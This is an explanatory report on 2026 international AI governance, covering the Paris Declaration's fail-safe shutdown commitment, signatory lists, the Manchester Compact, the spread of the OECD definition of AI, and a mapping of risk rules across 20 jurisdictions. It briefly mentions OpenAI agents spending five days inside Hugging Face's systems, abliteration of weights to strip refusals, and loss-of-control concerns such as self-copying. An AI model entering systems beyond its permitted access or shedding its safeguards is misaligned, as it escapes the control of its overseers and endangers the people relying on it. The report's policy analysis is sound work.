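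The list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They also include Kazakhstan, which in July had signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so a state could support both projects. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By the Bridgetown summit in late November, 32 states had signed.

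The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. But few of the states that signed the call have a frontier developer. Those without one can influence American and Chinese companies mainly as markets, for example by refusing to buy or allow in a model that no independent expert has tested.

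### Three commitments in Paris

France brought governments, companies and researchers together on 9 November and produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The declaration names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, whereas the statement from the 2025 Paris summit had no sentence on severe risk. It cites the Call for Control and the promises companies made in Seoul among its foundations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments.

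The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of test tools, results and similar material. If two companies then tested whether their models could find software flaws, outsiders could compare the scores. The signatories set no date for these commitments, and each one decides which findings are too sensitive to publish.

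In the next commitment, on responsibility, all signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. The effect of this promise depends on the country. The EU imposes legal duties, but the US federal government has set no binding safety standard for frontier models, so an American company may have little to comply with at home. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but do not promise to pass any.

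Finally, the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. They are more specific than the United States and China about what to report: serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and early signals of serious harm. But the detailed text is weaker than its opening sentence, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments make one firmer promise, to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

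### The promise to be able to shut a model down

The strongest duty in the declaration falls on developers. They commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". This commitment includes models in training or in internal use and is not qualified by "as appropriate".

The declaration commits companies to having the means to stop a model, but it does not state when they must use them. A developer could watch a model behave dangerously, leave it running and still keep this promise. The declaration also does not require anyone to test whether the mechanism works. A company can always cut the power to its own servers, so the hard part is noticing in time that it should. OpenAI's agents spent five days inside Hugging Face's systems in July. Real-time monitoring might have caught them sooner, but developers only "recognize the importance" of internal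 rules that require it.

The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Two signatories, Mistral AI and the German image-generator company Black Forest Labs, have published such models. Developers only "acknowledge" the related danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Although developers couldn't promise to switch off copies on other people's computers, they could promise to test whether their safeguards survive such changes before publishing the weights.

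The wording is weakest on outside testing. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testers today could argue that its existing practices do not include them. Elsewhere in the same commitment, all signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without any such condition, so the developers' clause weakens the general promise.

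### Who signed and who stayed away

The list of signatories changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four people from civil society organisations, among them Yoshua Bengio for his laboratory LawZero. The Dutch version of 10 November lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI or the civil society signatories. It also adds "verification" to the sentence on areas that need urgent results.

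The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI and Anthropic matter most for frontier risk. An advantage of having companies sign directly is that these two made promises even though the US government did not sign. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Britain signed, but its most important AI laboratory, the London-based Google DeepMind, did not.

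The United States, China and India did not sign the Paris Declaration. Neither did Germany or the European Commission, although both had signed the Call for Control in September. France, Japan and Britain signed in Paris but had not signed the September call. The difference between the texts may explain this. The Paris signatories only consider whether "a cooperation mechanism" would help, whereas the Call for Control proposes that UN members explore an institution able to verify compliance.

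Heads of government signed the declaration, but it does not look like a treaty. It has no clauses on ratification or disputes, the Dutch government classes it as a "diplomatic statement", and company executives, who cannot conclude treaties, also signed it. The three texts of that autumn compare as follows on Abbott and colleagues' scales.

| Scale | US–China channel | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
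|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: a political promise to set up a channel | Very low: the signatories mostly ask others to act | Low: many uses of "commit", without legal force |
| Precision | Very low: no definition of an incident | Low: testing and thresholds, but no levels | Mixed: a shutdown mechanism must exist, but outside testing is "as appropriate" |
| Delegation | None | None so far, though it proposes an institution | Low: national authorities set or recognise the standards |

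The Paris text is the most detailed of the three, but the US–China channel could prevent greater harm if an AI failure set off a crisis between the two countries. If the Paris signatories agree on how to classify incidents, the United States and China could use those categories in their channel without joining the declaration.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the two groups together. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he hoped to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU, in 2027. On 30 November his office named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It is meant to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, and called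 on all nations to agree that humans must always stay in control.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, which has already asked the group not to govern AI, could block a common text. The principle of human control should be the easiest to agree on. Xi said in Washington that AI development must always be under human control, and Bessent used similar language before the Shenzhen summit. Neither government has agreed to let an international body independently check its developers. Britain may therefore have to choose between a general statement that everyone signs, as in New Delhi, and a stricter one that only some members accept.

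Britain has no statute on frontier models to offer as an example. In September, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If the G20 talks drag on, British developers may have no new legal duties in the meantime.

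## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below grades the main texts of the nine cases on obligation, precision and delegation. Two cases have two rows because each involved two separate texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European declaration, 2018 | Very low | Low | None | The AI Act in 2024, mostly for other reasons |
| US national security commission's report, 2021 | None | High where it drafted clauses | None | Parts of a defence act; chip subsidies, which also had other causes |
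| Biden's executive order, 2023 | High for reporting, none for testing | High | Low | Revoked in January 2025; a voluntary review since 2026 |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | None for companies | High on industrial targets, low on safety | None | Local plans and subsidies; separate binding rules, mainly on content |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | High in form, once in force | Low on safety, by official accounts | Low, by official accounts | 38 founding members; China ratified in November |
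| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Low | Low | None | A scientific report; cooperation among testing institutes |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Low | Mixed | None | Frameworks from 12 companies; laws in three US states |
| UN resolution 79/325, 2025 | None on AI safety | High on the new bodies | Low | A panel, its first report and one Dialogue session |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | High in form, with many qualifiers | Low to moderate | Low | One ratification, by the EU; not in force |
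| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Low | Very low | None | No published definition of an incident by mid-November |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Low | Mixed | Low | Too recent to judge |

In these cases, legal force is a poor guide to results. The US commission's report was not binding, yet Congress enacted parts of it within a year. The Council of Europe's treaty has a much stronger legal form but has not yet changed any developer's duties. The type of action requested seems to matter more. Requests for a panel, a subsidy or a published document usually had some result, but requests to hold back a dangerous model rarely did.

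### How a non-binding text takes effect

A text influences policy most directly when a legislature acts on it. The US commission succeeded this way because it supplied clauses ready to enact and Congress already wanted to compete with China. It is hard to tell how much such a text changes what legislators do, since they tend to pick proposals they already like.

A text can also create an institution. The UN panel and the network of testing institutes have staff and a programme of work, so they can continue after governments lose interest in the original text. The testing network still existed when the New Delhi declaration left out severe risk.

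Critics can judge signatories by the text they signed. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for companies to publish a safety framework, so researchers could check which ones had done so. The best-known precedent is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding agreement in which the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow the next year to document violations. The authorities jailed many of its members, but the group's reports gave Western governments specific cases to raise. This kind of pressure works only if the promise is precise enough to check and critics can obtain the facts. Outsiders often lack those facts when the promise concerns a company's unreleased models.

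*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which voluntary guidance comes from a body with other powers over the recipient. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". After the export control directive of June 2026, American developers faced similar pressure to accept a voluntary review.

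Finally, legislators can copy a text's wording into law. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example.

### How the OECD's definition spread

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, and it contains five recommendations to governments and five principles for trustworthy AI, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, all 38 OECD members and eight other states signed it. The G20's leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month after its adoption.

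The original definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In November 2023 the OECD revised it to make clear that the Recommendation applied to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The OECD allowed for implicit objectives, added "content" to the list of outputs, and acknowledged that some systems keep changing after release.

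| Text | Status | Use of the OECD's wording |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Binding | Nearly all of the first sentence of the 2019 definition |
| European Commission's AI bill, April 2021 | Proposal | "Human-defined objectives" from 2019, but with "content" added to the outputs |
| Council of Europe treaty, May 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | Nearly all of the 2023 definition |
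| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Binding | Nearly all of the 2023 definition, in a different order |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Binding | Much of the 2023 definition, but used to define an AI "model" |

The Commission's bill included "content" more than two years before the OECD did, so the EU and the OECD probably influenced each other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing 37 studies, selected from 896 academic records, and more than 80 official and technical documents. It traces most of the definitions in laws and standards to the OECD, including those of the US standards agency NIST. The OECD in turn revised its own definition partly to align it with the law the EU was negotiating.

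The wording of a definition determines what a law covers. The AI Act applies only to systems that "infer" how to produce their output, so it covers a chatbot that has learned from text but not a tax calculator that only applies rules written by people. With a shared definition, a company also doesn't have to work out separately in each country whether its product counts as AI.

The definition spread more easily than the OECD's principles, probably because a government commits itself to very little by agreeing on what AI is. The duties attached to the definition also differ widely. In the EU, a company can be fined over a system that the definition covers, whereas a party to the Council of Europe's treaty may meet its duty regarding private companies with voluntary measures. Not every government has adopted the definition. By January 2025, 13 US states had issued executive orders on AI, and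 Faveri and colleagues cite an analysis that found no consistent definition among them.

Copying can also create problems that the original drafters did not have to solve. The OECD (2024) explained that its definition sets out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation, and it deliberately left liability aside. The AI Act, by contrast, gives some duties to the provider of a model and others to the provider of a system built on it, so it must clearly distinguish models from systems.

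Suppose a company takes an open-weight model, trains it further on medical records, adds a search tool and sells the result to hospitals. If the product gives dangerous advice, the cause may lie in the original model, the extra training or the search tool. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD's documents do not consistently distinguish models from systems. The documents variously describe a model as a representation of the outside world, a component of a system and the function that turns a system's inputs into outputs. Courts could not always separate the causes of harm as clearly as one did in a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues cite. It convicted the developers of a companion chatbot of producing obscene material because the parts they had built around the model had led it to generate that material.

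Frontier models have no equally influential definition. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or one of its types, such as generative AI, in 17 jurisdictions. Just over two-thirds did not mention the ability to perform many different tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. A company that sells in several countries must therefore check each definition.

### A map of 20 jurisdictions

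Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, India, Kenya and Peru. By their test, none of these hosts a frontier developer. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to find many of the provisions and checked every entry against the original text. They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing.

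Only 20 of the 101 relevant instruments found were binding. Six of those 20 were secondary law, meaning regulations or decrees that are made under a statute and usually supply the details needed to apply it. Only one of the six, a South Korean decree, was made under a general AI statute.

The instruments contained 382 provisions in the four areas, and 85 of these (22%) were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together 52% of the total. Britain had 12 and South Korea had eight. By the study's count, ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

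Brazil's high count is weak evidence of how it regulates frontier models, because its binding provisions come from criminal, electoral and judicial rules, such as those on how courts may use AI. Its general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Britain's 12 provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

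The gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding is widest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI statute, applied to the company that built the model. According to the study's summary, however, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding testing duty on a model developer.

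Even the EU and South Korea define the most capable models differently. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the EU's, and also requires that a model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore normally be subject to the stricter duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

The researchers generally made one record per section of a text, so a duty spread over three sections of a law counts three times. They based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so fully. They left out military and national security rules and chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages they could read. The figures describe only these 20 jurisdictions and are not a global estimate.

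### What the studies can show about cause

Two other studies from 2026 compare official texts in different ways. Prabhakar and colleagues designed a scoring system for seven countries and the EU. They tie each score to a particular provision and exclude computing power and national wealth, so that countries do not score well just for being rich. They assess written policy but do not estimate enforcement or outcomes, so two countries could receive the same score even if only one inspects companies.

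Golpayegani and colleagues examined 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the UN and similar bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and the team used software to identify recurring topics across all 13. The EU's documents shifted from the language of ethics to that of compliance and enforcement, a change the researchers call a "regulatory turn". They also found that different bodies used the same terms, such as "trustworthy", for different values.

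The regulatory turn partly results from the choice of documents. Eight of the 13 came from the EU. Four of those were early texts by an expert group, and the other four were the AI Act and three documents that help to apply it. Texts about a regulation naturally use the language of regulation. The EU did change what it published, but that does not show that the ethics guidelines led to the Act.

None of the three studies can establish that a declaration caused a law, because they compare texts and not the decisions behind them. Governments that sign declarations may already be more willing to regulate. A separate event may also have led to both the declarations and the laws, as when the success of ChatGPT prompted new summits and new legislation at around the same time.

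Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions in the mapping endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but only about half of those 17 have binding provisions of their own. Of the three that did not endorse it, Peru and Taiwan have binding provisions and South Africa has none. Three cases are too few to show whether endorsement and binding provisions are related, and Taiwan was unlikely to be invited to a summit that China attended.

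### Whether soft law prepares binding law or replaces it

Supporters of soft law value its speed. The Seoul commitments came six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years after it proposed the Act. Soft law is also easier to correct, which matters when nobody yet knows which tests work. Supporters expect good practice to become binding over time. One analyst whom Schwab and colleagues cite calls this "convergence through practice", in which companies first adopt voluntary tests, customers and standards bodies then come to expect them, and legislators can eventually require what most companies already do.

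Critics reply that governments can use soft law to avoid harder decisions. Csernatoni accepts that voluntary commitments are important in the early stages of regulating a technology. But she argues that without enforcement, companies "pick and choose which guidelines to follow", and that competition for technological superiority may start a race to the bottom. A government can then present a summit declaration as progress while AI developers in its country change nothing.

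Climate agreements offer evidence for both views. The 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a treaty. Leaders instead wrote a non-binding accord that aimed to keep warming below 2°C and invited each country to name its own target. Six years later, the Paris Agreement put much of this design into a binding treaty. It covered the United States and China, neither of which had been required to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol.

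The same history supports the critics, because the accord's voluntary approach carried over into the treaty. Kyoto had set binding numerical targets for rich countries, whereas the Paris Agreement obliges a country to set a target and report on it, but not to meet it. Yet Kyoto's binding targets did not guarantee compliance either. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

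In arms control, soft law worked best when it included inspections. Thirty-five states agreed in Stockholm in 1986, without a treaty, to announce large military exercises in Europe at least 42 days in advance and to admit inspectors on request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next year. In 1990, after practice under the Stockholm agreement, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a binding treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft and required far more inspections. The binding treaty did not last, however, because Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

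A later episode fits the critics' account better. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and both sides quickly removed thousands of warheads. But the promises provided for no inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of not keeping them fully. No treaty limiting these weapons followed, so the informal promises took the place of a lasting agreement.

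AI has examples of both. California, New York and Illinois turned the promise to publish a safety framework into law within about two years. Britain, by contrast, plans to put international principles before its own AI bill. The Stockholm example suggests asking whether a voluntary text already contains checks that a later law could adopt. By that test, the incident reports promised in Paris could be useful if the signatories agree on a format and send them.

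A binding law in one large market may limit competition elsewhere, but experts disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full safety documents. Another argument is that the EU's code of practice requires changes to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for tests and safeguards than for paperwork, and it depends on developers continuing to sell their best models in Europe.

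### Recurring gaps

The body that understands a model's dangers usually lacks the power to act on them. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions in the mapping have an AI safety institute or a similar testing body, but only the EU's AI Office can enforce anything based on its findings. Governments have been quicker to fund testing than to require it, perhaps because creating an institute meets less opposition than imposing a legal duty. Each country could close this gap through its own law without waiting for an international agreement.

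Security exemptions are harder to remove. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty and the UN's Dialogue have similar limits. South Korea's statute leaves the details of its exemption to a presidential decree, so the government can change them without the legislature. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers. But governments are major users of powerful AI, and these exemptions leave some of their riskiest uses outside the ordinary rules.

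Many texts name a danger without defining it. Schwab and colleagues found four quite different approaches to loss of control:

- Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that can autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-copying and a switch that stops the system.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice tells a company not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

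A developer could satisfy one of these and fail another. None of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

Vague terms also make verification harder, because an inspector needs to know what to look for. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 let an organisation assess itself and 30 allow or require an independent assessor, with some overlap. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Absolute bans are often the weakest on verification, since 27 of the 39 specify no way to detect a breach. At the international level, neither the US–China channel nor the Paris Declaration gives an outside body the right to inspect a laboratory.

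The last gap is that a new government can undo what its predecessor agreed. Biden's reporting duty ended with his successor's signature. Chile's AI bill has stalled since a new administration took office in March 2026, and South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April. Statutes and treaties take longer both to make and to undo, so a government that wants to act quickly on AI often has to choose a form that its successor can easily cancel.

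Technical groundwork is more likely to survive a change of government because it commits the next government to little. When President Trump ordered a new AI policy in January 2025 to replace Biden's, his order used the same statutory definition of AI as Biden's order had. Congress had taken that definition almost word for word from the OECD.
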